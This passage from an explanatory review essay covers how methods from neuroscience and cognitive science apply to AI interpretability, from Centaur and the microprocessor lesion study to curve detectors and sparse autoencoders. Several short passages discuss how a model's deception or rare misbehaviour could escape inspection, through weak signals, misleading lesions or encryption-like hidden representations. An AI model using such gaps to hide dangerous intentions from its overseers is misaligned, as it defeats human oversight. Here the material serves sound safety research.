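The first term is zero when student and teacher agree. The second keeps the student's weights, θ, close to their original values, θ<sub>0</sub>, so that the student retains what it has already learned.

On a new set of questions about broadly different things, the students' rate of agreement with the majority of people rose from 35–57% to 66–69%. A typical person agreed with the majority 62% of the time.

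The models also improved at ordinary tasks. When they had to learn each category from a single labelled photograph, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model's accuracy at recognising breeds of pet rose 2.7-fold. All the models also did better when the data changed between training and testing, for example when they learned "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and were tested on poodles and German shepherds. On a set of photographs chosen because they confuse classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Because these photographs were unaltered, the result is only weak evidence about how the models would perform under deliberate attack.

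In a control experiment by Muttenthaler and colleagues, students trained with a teacher that had never learned from people still made most of the gain in learning from one example, so much of this improvement did not come from the human judgments. The teacher that had learned from people did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, usually by a small margin. SigLIP2, a newer vision model, was better to begin with and gained less. On unusual or damaged images, the training made little difference to it or made it worse. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes a forerunner of the method that made models trained on captioned images better at spotting anomalies but did not help models trained only on ImageNet.

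Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relationship, in which the models with representations most like people's and those with representations least like people's learned best from a few examples. They concluded that human-like representations are often sufficient for learning well from limited data, but not necessary.

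The result most relevant to safety concerns uncertainty. People take longer over difficult choices, so their response times are a rough measure of doubt. Before training, the models' uncertainty about broadly different things barely correlated with these times (−0.01 to 0.18). After training, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51. People can better judge when to check a model's answers if it is uncertain in the same cases as they are.

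### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

In July 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues applied a similar idea to decisions in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. The topics included gambling, memory, learning and planning. They then created a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict what each person chose next. They left the original weights fixed and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

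Centaur's score is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. Its score of 0.44 for people who were not in its training data corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama. Psychologists had designed the specialised models for particular tasks.

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
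|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story around a familiar task (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure of the task (three options to gamble on, not two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur also predicted choices in moral dilemmas and economic games that were not in its training data. Its internal activity became better at predicting fMRI recordings of brain activity, although Binz and colleagues had trained it only on behaviour.

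Centaur's developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Critics reply that a model can predict choices without revealing how people make them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could probably learn to predict any data with some statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test based only on outputs could fail to distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not.

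*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a gambling task. One of two options pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts people will repeat their last choice will be right on most turns, since people rarely switch. But if the model plays the game itself, it will stick with the first option even after the odds swap.

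They then let Centaur play. On some runs it kept choosing the original option after the swap, while the untrained Llama, although worse at prediction, adapted more appropriately. In another task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not show this pattern. When Binz and colleagues had earlier let Centaur play the same task, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and had a similar tendency to explore. Both findings can be true because different strategies can produce similar averages. On a card-sorting test from outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people and predicted their choices less well than a specialised model did.

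Other critics suspected that Centaur ignored the tasks and continued patterns in each person's earlier choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested this on 14 smaller models trained on the same data. When the researchers hid what people had seen and the feedback they had received, but left their earlier choices visible, the models lost 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. The models were therefore using the content of the tasks.

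Their other results suggest that such training has limited benefits in unfamiliar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur at predicting how new people would behave in familiar experiments. But on 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of the 14 models beat the best model not trained on human choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that these models are not theories of cognition, but think they are useful for estimating how predictable people's behaviour is in a given task, and so how much a theory still has to explain.

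Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur in this way. They asked another language model to suggest how people chose between two products with conflicting expert ratings, and turned its suggestion into a simple formula. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formula did not. Those choices showed that people gave more weight to the better experts than the formula did. The corrected formula fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and people could understand it.

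The difference between predicting and explaining behavior matters for a safe assistant. A model like Centaur might correctly predict that the man with the magazines will bump into the cupboard again. The assistant could not work out from that prediction alone that it should open the doors, because the helpful action depends on what the man wants.

### Actions, parts and memories

In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and colleagues propose changing the design of AI rather than its training data. They start from predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects itself when it is wrong. Language models also learn by prediction, but Rao and colleagues think these models lack three things that brains have.

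The first is a proper role for actions. A language model can write that an avocado is soft without ever having pressed one. Rao and colleagues would give an AI two separate networks, a world model *f* and a policy π:

*a<sub>t</sub>* = π(*s<sub>t</sub>*)

*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*)

The policy chooses an action, and the world model predicts what will happen next. The AI then compares the prediction with the result, which should help it notice when it believes something false. Engineers could also change what the AI does without altering its knowledge of the world. At present, training a language model to behave well changes the same network that stores its knowledge.

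Rao and colleagues also want AI to build plans from reusable parts, a property called compositional structure. A trip to buy avocados includes walking to the car, driving and finding the right shelf, which a person can recombine for other errands. In their design, a higher level sets a goal such as "drive to the shop" and a lower level works out the movements. People might be able to check the higher-level plan without following every detail.

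Finally, they would add an episodic memory, modelled on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores particular events. The AI would save surprising experiences and replay them, in new combinations, during a sleep-like period. It could then keep learning after its initial training.

The evidence for these ideas comes mostly from brains and small models. Researchers have found neurons that signal prediction errors, and they can detect a mouse's next movement in activity across most of its cortex. Small versions of the design have learned to break objects into parts and to navigate mazes made of familiar rooms. Earlier work by others showed that adding a memory to a network can make it more capable. But Rao and colleagues have not built the full system at the scale of a modern language model, and they report no test of whether it would be safer. Models without this design have also improved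 on some of the weaknesses they listed in 2025, such as poor planning over many steps.

Their safety argument is also incomplete. They suggest that each part of the world model could be a transformer, but a transformer is still hard to understand when it is part of a larger system. Continual learning might even make oversight harder, as Byrnes warns.

### The bitter lesson

The main objection to all designs based on theories of thought is Sutton's "bitter lesson" that more computation and data beat human insight. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, where building human knowledge into programs helped at first, but methods based on search and learning eventually did better. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to build in by hand, and that researchers should instead build systems that can discover them.

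The experiments with human data largely support him. Centaur, a general language model with a little extra training, beat psychologists' specialised models in all but one of the experiments on which Binz and colleagues compared them. Oh and Gobet found that larger models did better on unfamiliar experiments. The vision models learned a human-like hierarchy of concepts from examples, though nobody had built one into them. In both projects, human knowledge was more useful as training data than as a guide to designing the model.

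One reply is that Sutton's examples are about high scores, while safety also depends on which errors a system makes and whether people can predict them. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 decisions and get 100 wrong, and people have time to check 500. If the first system assigns low confidence to 500 decisions that include all its errors, people can check those and catch all 100. If the second assigns the same confidence to every decision, people can only check 500 at random and will catch about five. The first system is much safer to use even though both have the same score.

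This is a good reason to care about more than accuracy, but it doesn't show that engineers must build AI from a theory of the mind. They could train a general model to report its confidence accurately and test it on cases where people know the answer. Theories of how people think would still help engineers choose those cases.

Human-like errors are easier to anticipate, but they are not always the safest kind, because the person checking the system is likely to make them too. If a model is confident wherever people are confident, its confidence will be no help in spotting the mistakes that most people share. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable.

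## Testing the methods of neuroscience on systems already understood

Researchers can study an existing AI with the methods of neuroscience, instead of designing one to resemble a brain or a mind. But those methods need testing first. An analysis of brain recordings can easily lead to a convincing but false explanation, and nobody understands a brain well enough to say whether the analysis is right. Researchers can therefore test the methods on a system whose workings they already know.

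### A microchip in place of an animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio.

An earlier project had removed the casing of several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring. The photographs of the chip that Jonas and Kording studied showed 3,510 transistors. The project's members inferred another 1,018 supporting transistors from the layout, but Jonas and Kording analysed only the 3,510. The wiring diagram was good enough to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as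 if they were three behaviours of one animal. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick.

Computer science students learn that such a chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). The chip adds with circuits called adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

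Neuroscientists often infer what part of a brain does from what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording first tried this lesion method, jamming each transistor in the "on" position in turn and checking whether each of three games still drew its first picture. In 1,565 cases this made no difference, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor helps with something simple, such as adding two digits, and would probably matter in a different set of games if the researchers had chosen other ones. But a neuroscientist who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that the last group included "Donkey Kong transistors".

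Jonas and Kording next measured tuning curves, which show how strongly a neuron responds to different values of a variable, such as the angle of an edge. They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared the rate of spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five examples they present have no direct role in setting it. The activity of these transistors probably changed between stages of the game, as the brightness did.

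The table gives the results of the other methods.

| Method | Result | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including some that store information and some that control registers | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how it computes |
| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs seemed almost independent, but the group was strongly coordinated | Brain recordings often show the same pattern, which does not reveal what the coordination is for |
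| Averaging activity over small regions, much as fMRI does | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence them | The first finding is right and the second is wrong |
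| Summarising all the activity with six patterns (dimensionality reduction) | Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory | The signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

Many of these results looked like published findings about brains, and some were true, but together they fell far short of the students' description. More data would not have helped, since Jonas and Kording already had the state of every transistor at every moment. A blog post from that month, *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), notes that The Economist's cover called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty".

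### Whether the chip was a fair test

Tyler Benster writes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that the article was controversial. The obvious objection is that a brain, unlike a chip, has hundreds of types of neuron, and each neuron is noisy and has far more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording reply that most such differences should make the chip easier to understand. But they grant that the parts of a large mammal's brain are much more specialised, so a lesion may reveal more in a brain than in a chip.

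A more important difference for AI is where task-specific information is stored. A processor can run any program, and Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall in its code, not in the transistors, so a search for a Donkey Kong transistor was bound to fail. But a trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, so some of its parts may be specialised for one task.

Lesion experiments can also mislead researchers who study artificial networks. Suppose that switching off one part of a language model stops it from deceiving people. That part might produce the deception, or it might only track what people know, which the model also needs in order to help them. A developer who removed it could lose a useful ability and leave the motive to deceive intact.

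Jonas and Kording also accept that better experiments would have taught them more. If they could have made the chip repeat a single calculation, a lesion would have shown which transistors that calculation needed. If they had started from the theory that the chip contains adders, they could have looked for one. Krakauer and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, call the chip result sobering and question whether examining a processor is the best way to find out what governs its behaviour.

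These are good defences of the methods, but they hold only if researchers already have a reasonable guess about what to look for. Someone could have told Jonas and Kording about adders because people designed the chip, but nobody designed the algorithms in a language model.

### What complete access makes possible

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay argues that artificial networks are a better test of neuroscience's methods than a chip, because they are more like brains and they learn rather than follow a design. Researchers also have complete access to them, even during learning.

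Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip, so access alone does not produce understanding. It does make explanations much easier to test. Lindsay proposes four grades for a method, according to what happens when researchers use it on a network:

1. The results are empty or impossible to interpret.
2. They give some intuition but do not suggest an experiment.
3. They suggest an experiment.
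4. The experiment confirms them.

Her example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. An analysis might suggest that the network represents the digit and the noise in separate patterns of activity. If so, removing the noise patterns should make the network better at recognising digits, which researchers can test.

Neuroscientists can attribute a puzzling result to an area they didn't record or a chemical they didn't measure. Researchers who study an artificial network can measure every part of it, so if they still can't explain it, either their methods are inadequate or no simple explanation exists.

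AI researchers can also run the experiments that Jonas and Kording wished for. They can give a model two inputs that differ in only one respect, which comes close to isolating a single computation. They can copy a pattern of activity from one run into another, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with addition. They can then restore the original network and try another experiment, whereas a neuroscientist can't undo a lesion. All this requires the model's weights, however, which companies often don't release.

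Lindsay would rather test methods on networks that nobody understands yet. Researchers who know the right answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing, and a simple example may have the kind of answer they expect. She also wants them to decide in advance which tests to run and then report them all, so that failures are not left out. Lindsay and David Bau make a similar case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*. According to The Transmitter, she has proposed merging the study of brains and artificial networks into one field, and thinks neuroscience would gain the most because it still has no general theory of the brain.

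### Networks with known answers

Other researchers want to know the right answer in advance, because otherwise they can't easily tell how much a method has missed. One way is to write the algorithm first. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know what each part does. Such networks differ from those that learn from data, so InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, contains transformers with the same known algorithms but with weights and activity closer to those of ordinary trained networks.

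*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on this collection to test whether AI agents can explain circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together perform a task. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 labelled components. The agent receives a circuit and has to work out what each component does. It does not have to find the circuit, which an investigator of a real model would have to do first.

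Researchers have tested methods for comparing brains and models in a similar way. *System Identification of Neural Systems* used known artificial networks in place of brain recordings and tested whether the usual methods, including the kind of linear prediction behind brain scores, could identify the right network. The methods' success varied widely. This agrees with Avitan and Golan's later finding that a flexible comparison with human judgments often picks the wrong vision model.

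Benchmarks with known answers can expose a bad method, but a good result on them is weaker evidence that a method is good. People wrote the programs being tested, so people can understand every answer. A large model may use an algorithm that nobody has thought of. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites work suggesting that some computations may have no accurate description in ordinary language. The review adds that a circuit may account for only part of what a model does, and that it is hard to show the circuit is sufficient or the only one that fits. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers have no accepted measure of how accurate or complete such an explanation is.

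### Strong signals can hide important ones

Researchers can also train a network on a task they invented, so they know what it must compute but not how. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) used this approach in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* to ask whether the strongest signals in a network are the most important ones.

One of their networks received 32 inputs, each either 0 or 1, and had to report two features:

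easy = *A*

hard = (*W* + *X* + *Y* + *Z*) mod 2

For the easy feature, the network only has to copy one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so knowing three of the four gives no information about its value. The network learned to output both features perfectly, even for new inputs, and the two were equally important to its task.

The researchers then looked at the layer just before the output and measured how much of its activity each feature explained:

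*R*<sup>2</sup> = 1 − Σ‖*r*(*x*) − *r̂*(*x*)‖<sup>2</sup> / Σ‖*r*(*x*)‖<sup>2</sup>

Here *r*(*x*) is the layer's activity for input *x*, minus its average, and *r̂*(*x*) is the best linear prediction of that activity from the feature's value alone. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variation and the hard one about 5%. This gap did not hurt the network's accuracy, because a tenfold difference in variation is only about a threefold difference in the size of the signal, which the output layer can offset with larger weights.

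It could easily mislead an investigator, though. Researchers often plot a network's activity along the two directions in which it varies most. In this network, the plot showed two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions.

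Among features of equal difficulty, those present in 10% of the training examples also had weaker signals than those present in 50%, although the network learned them all. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the hard and easy features' signals, but did not close it. The rest of the gap arose mostly because a hard feature can be calculated in several ways, so its signal can be spread over different intermediate steps. The researchers could find those steps only because they knew which four inputs to look at.

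The bias sometimes favours features that are harder to learn. In one experiment with images, a common type of vision network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some bias appeared in all the main types of network tested, including transformers.

Suppose a model misbehaves only under a rare combination of conditions. Its network must represent that combination, but perhaps only weakly. An inspector who studied the strongest signals would learn what the model usually does but could miss the misbehavior. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many separate features, may have the same weakness, because they are trained to reconstruct the activity, and reconstructing its strongest parts reduces the error most. The experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, so they show that an inspector could make this mistake but not how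 often it would happen with a large language model.

The same bias affects comparisons between networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on both an easy feature and a hard one. It looked very similar to a network trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. If brains have a similar bias, a language model could get a high brain score by matching the simple features and missing the complex ones. Even a model that matches a person's brain as well as another person's brain does might still miss the complex features, since two people could represent the same complex feature in different ways.

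Homomorphic encryption, a technique from cryptography, is an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so every intermediate step looks meaningless to anyone without the key. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency may push brains and networks towards simpler representations. But homomorphic encryption shows that a system can use information that an observer cannot find, so a safety check that finds no sign of a dangerous intention does not by itself prove there is none.

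### Explanations that fail in new situations

Researchers often try to understand a network by replacing part of it with a simpler version and explaining that instead. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simpler version still behaves like the original when the inputs change.

Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. After "( [ ]", for example, the model should predict ")", because that closes the bracket still open. The model learned to find the latest unclosed bracket using attention. The researchers then reduced the information that guides this attention to as few as four dimensions, keeping the ones that varied most. On patterns of brackets like those in training, the simplified model made the same prediction as the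 original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, the simplified model often made a different prediction.

Another simplification had the opposite fault of making the model look more capable than it was. The researchers made the model attend to a single bracket at a time instead of spreading its attention. The simplified version matched the original well on new patterns, but it did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original was right only about 75% of the time.

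The researchers also trained larger models to predict the next character in programs written in Java. Simplified versions matched these models better on Java than on other programming languages. This gap was largest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. Deeper nesting in Java caused no such gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

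Neuroscientists have had the same problem. Early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so experiments with still bars could not have revealed what those cells do.

In a safety check, an explanation that underestimates how well an ability carries over to new situations could lead developers to miss a dangerous skill, and one that overestimates it could lead them to trust a safeguard that will fail. Checking the explanation against additional ordinary inputs would reveal neither error, so developers need to test it in unusual situations, preferably ones they did not use to find it. Friedman and colleagues think including unusual inputs from the start might also help, but a feature with a weak signal could still disappear when researchers simplify the network.

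### Controls, causal tests and levels of explanation

Neuroscience and psychology have had decades to learn from mistakes like these, and some of their habits, such as the use of controls, transfer well to AI. In *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, Lampinen describes experiments on whether explanations help a language model learn from examples in its prompt. He and his colleagues compared real explanations with true but irrelevant statements, and with the same explanations attached to the wrong problems. Only the correctly matched explanations gave the full benefit, so the extra text alone was not responsible. For studies of a model's internals, an untrained network is a useful control. If a method finds a concept just as easily in random weights, its results do not show what the model learned.

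Another method is the causal test, in which researchers change a signal and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the network's activity with and without each of their two features, then added or subtracted that difference. This reversed the network's answers about one feature without changing its answers about the other. For the hard feature, a smaller change was enough to reverse the answers, so a weak signal can be easier to disturb.

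A causal test can confirm that a signal matters, but it cannot show that researchers have found every signal that does. Researchers usually choose which signals to alter by using methods that favour strong ones. A large change to one signal can also mask the effects of others, making it look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend first describing behaviour thoroughly, in many different settings, and then checking how much of it the known signals explain. In their small network, this would immediately have shown that something besides the easy feature was affecting behaviour. A large language model does too many things for anyone to describe them all, so developers would have to concentrate on the behaviour that could do the most harm.

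He and colleagues want researchers to connect Marr's levels, because a finding at one level limits what can be true at the others. Suppose a study claims that a model writes grammatical sentences. An account of its algorithm might be that the model finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks a matching verb. An account of its parts might identify the artificial neurons that represent "plural". If changing those neurons does not change the verb, at least one of the accounts is wrong or incomplete.

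*Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* explains why researchers need this connection. Methods that start from behaviour can predict what a system will do but seldom show where to intervene, while methods that start from the parts allow interventions but seldom predict behaviour in general. A developer worried about deception needs both prediction and intervention. If a supposed deception circuit is just as active when a model makes an honest mistake, the developer has either found the wrong circuit or defined deception too loosely, and should find out which before using the circuit to detect deception.

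## Neurons, circuits and concept directions in language models

Researchers who want to connect a language model's behaviour to its parts first have to decide what counts as a part. In the 2010s, researchers studying image networks mostly began with single artificial neurons. Later researchers turned to patterns of activity across many neurons, as many neuroscientists had done earlier.

### Single neurons and whole populations

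The older view in neuroscience is called Sherringtonian, after Charles Sherrington, a physiologist who explained reflexes by tracing signals from one nerve cell to the next. It holds that thinking can be explained in the same way, by describing how particular neurons receive signals, transform them and pass them on through particular connections. In a standard example, monkeys watch a cloud of moving dots and show with an eye movement which way the dots are drifting. Neurons in one visual area, MT, each respond to motion in a preferred direction. Neurons in another area, LIP, add up these signals over time, and the monkey moves its eyes when the total reaches a threshold.

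The Hopfieldian view is named after the physicist John Hopfield, who showed how a network could store memories in the joint activity of all its units. The view treats the activity of a thousand neurons as a single point in a thousand-dimensional space and thinking as the movement of that point, with the wiring between particular cells secondary. It also fits the dots experiment, because the sum of the evidence appears in the combined activity of LIP neurons even though many of them do not add it up individually.

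In another experiment, monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and later had to recognise or recall them. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to combinations of picture and task. The neurons' combined activity varied in more independent ways when the monkeys answered correctly than when they made mistakes, a difference that could not have been seen in any single neuron.

Extra dimensions help, for example, when an animal should respond only if it sees exactly one of two pictures. Let *x* and *y* each be 1 if the corresponding picture is present and 0 if it is absent. The four possible cases are the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and no straight line separates the middle two from the others. But neurons that respond only to both pictures together add a third coordinate, *xy*. The sum *x* + *y* − 2*xy* is 1 when the animal should respond and 0 when it should not.

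The Sherringtonian view still has good evidence, such as the dopamine neurons that signal errors in predicted reward. Hopfieldians answer that single cells respond as they do because of how the whole population represents the task. Both sides accept that neurons and their connections produce the population's activity, but they disagree about whether an explanation of thinking should start from the neurons and connections or from the activity.

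### Ten neurons that detect curves

The most thorough attempt to understand an artificial network neuron by neuron began at OpenAI. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative: that neural networks contain meaningful features, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear; that the weights between features form circuits that people can read as algorithms; and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

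Their main example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron seemed to respond to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered nearly all angles. The network had been trained only to name the objects in photographs, not to find curves.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested this interpretation with methods that they took partly from visual neuroscience:

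1. They generated images that made each neuron fire as strongly as possible. The images consistently contained curves.
2. They rotated photographs that excited one neuron and plotted the responses of the whole family as tuning curves. As one neuron stopped firing, the next one started.
3. They drew artificial curves with different angles, sizes and colours. The neurons cared about the angle, tolerated a wide range of sizes and mostly ignored colour. Some simple drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above average.
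4. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how one of the neurons had responded to them. The patches that excited it most were almost all curves.

In the last test, however, the neuron fired in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the weak responses were to patches that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. When the researchers weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Some of the rest came from faint curves that he had missed.

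Jonas and Kording's microchip experiments showed that tuning curves alone would not be convincing, so Olah and colleagues also examined the weights. Each curve detector gets much of its input from cruder curve detectors in the layer before. The strong positive weights from a cruder detector with the same orientation form a curve, so the neuron responds to short, correctly angled pieces of curve at each point along the arc. Detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it.

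The researchers then used this explanation to rebuild the circuit, setting every weight by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the hand-built neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of angles and sizes. Nobody has done anything comparable for the brain's curve-detecting cells.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes between an explanation that predicts a network's outputs and one whose intermediate steps also match the network's. The case for the curve detectors is strong because the researchers read the algorithm from the original weights before rebuilding it, although they still could not say what many of the smaller weights were for.

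The project was also slow, and Cammarata and colleagues spent months understanding the family when they had expected to need a week. They say that the main function of most neurons is easy to see at a glance and that only a complete account takes so long. But the details can matter for a safety check. They found that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations, so some of the fragility that attackers exploit is already present in these early layers.

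### Why one neuron can have several meanings

A bigger obstacle to the neuron-by-neuron approach is that some neurons in the same network respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that excite it most contain whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny bonnets, so it is not responding to a feature that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them covers 25 possible relationships between concepts, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them matter.

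They also found a clue to how polysemantic neurons arise. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information across several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a neuron for cars alone. The researchers named this superposition and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

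Two neurons can hold three features in this way. Suppose the features correspond to the following directions, which are 120 degrees apart:

*d*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0), *d*<sub>2</sub> = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*<sub>3</sub> = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read each feature by multiplying each number in the activity by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and setting a negative total to zero. If only the first feature is present, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the layer reads all three features correctly. If the first two are present together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the layer reads each of them as 0.5, half its true strength. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, such as cars and dogs in close-up photographs. In a space with many dimensions, a network can use a vast number of directions that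 barely interfere with one another.

Neurons in language models turned out to be harder to interpret than those in image networks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's researchers soon found some neurons with a clear meaning, but that the great majority were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. He estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

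A neuron can also look simpler than it is. In a 2021 study, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT. With sentences from a different dataset, the neuron seemed to respond to something else. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the search for single-neuron meanings to neuroscience's old idea of a "gnostic cell" that fires only for one's grandmother. They add that large models have millions of neurons and that researchers have no accepted way to choose which ones to study.

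A language model may have no single neuron for deception that could be switched off to make it safe. If a neuron involved in deception is polysemantic, switching it off would also damage whatever else it represents.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions in the activity of many neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions, and they took one from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges and stripes. They trained a program to describe small patches of natural photographs as sums of basic patterns, using as few patterns as possible for each patch. It learned short stripes at various angles and widths, much like those that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to most strongly. Their method, sparse coding, can learn a large set of patterns while using only a few to describe each patch.

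A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to a model's internal activity. For activity *x*, it computes a list of feature strengths *f* and then tries to reconstruct *x* from them:

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many more features than neurons. Training adjusts both sets of weights, *W*, and both offsets, *b*, to minimise

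*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>*

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of features. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best description of each new image patch, while a sparse autoencoder calculates its description in one step. Neither method needs the features to be specified in advance. Researchers name the autoencoder's features afterwards by looking at the text that activates each one, and often have another language model do this.

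The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. Suppose a single feature should have strength 1. The autoencoder chooses the *f* that minimises (1 − *f*)<sup>2</sup> + λ*f*, which is *f* = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this bias in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separately estimating which features are active and how strong they are.

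Sparse autoencoders have revealed features that the study of single neurons missed. In InceptionV1, the neurons that detect curves left gaps at certain angles, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to curves at those angles. In Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features, some as specific as genres of music that express discontent. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes.

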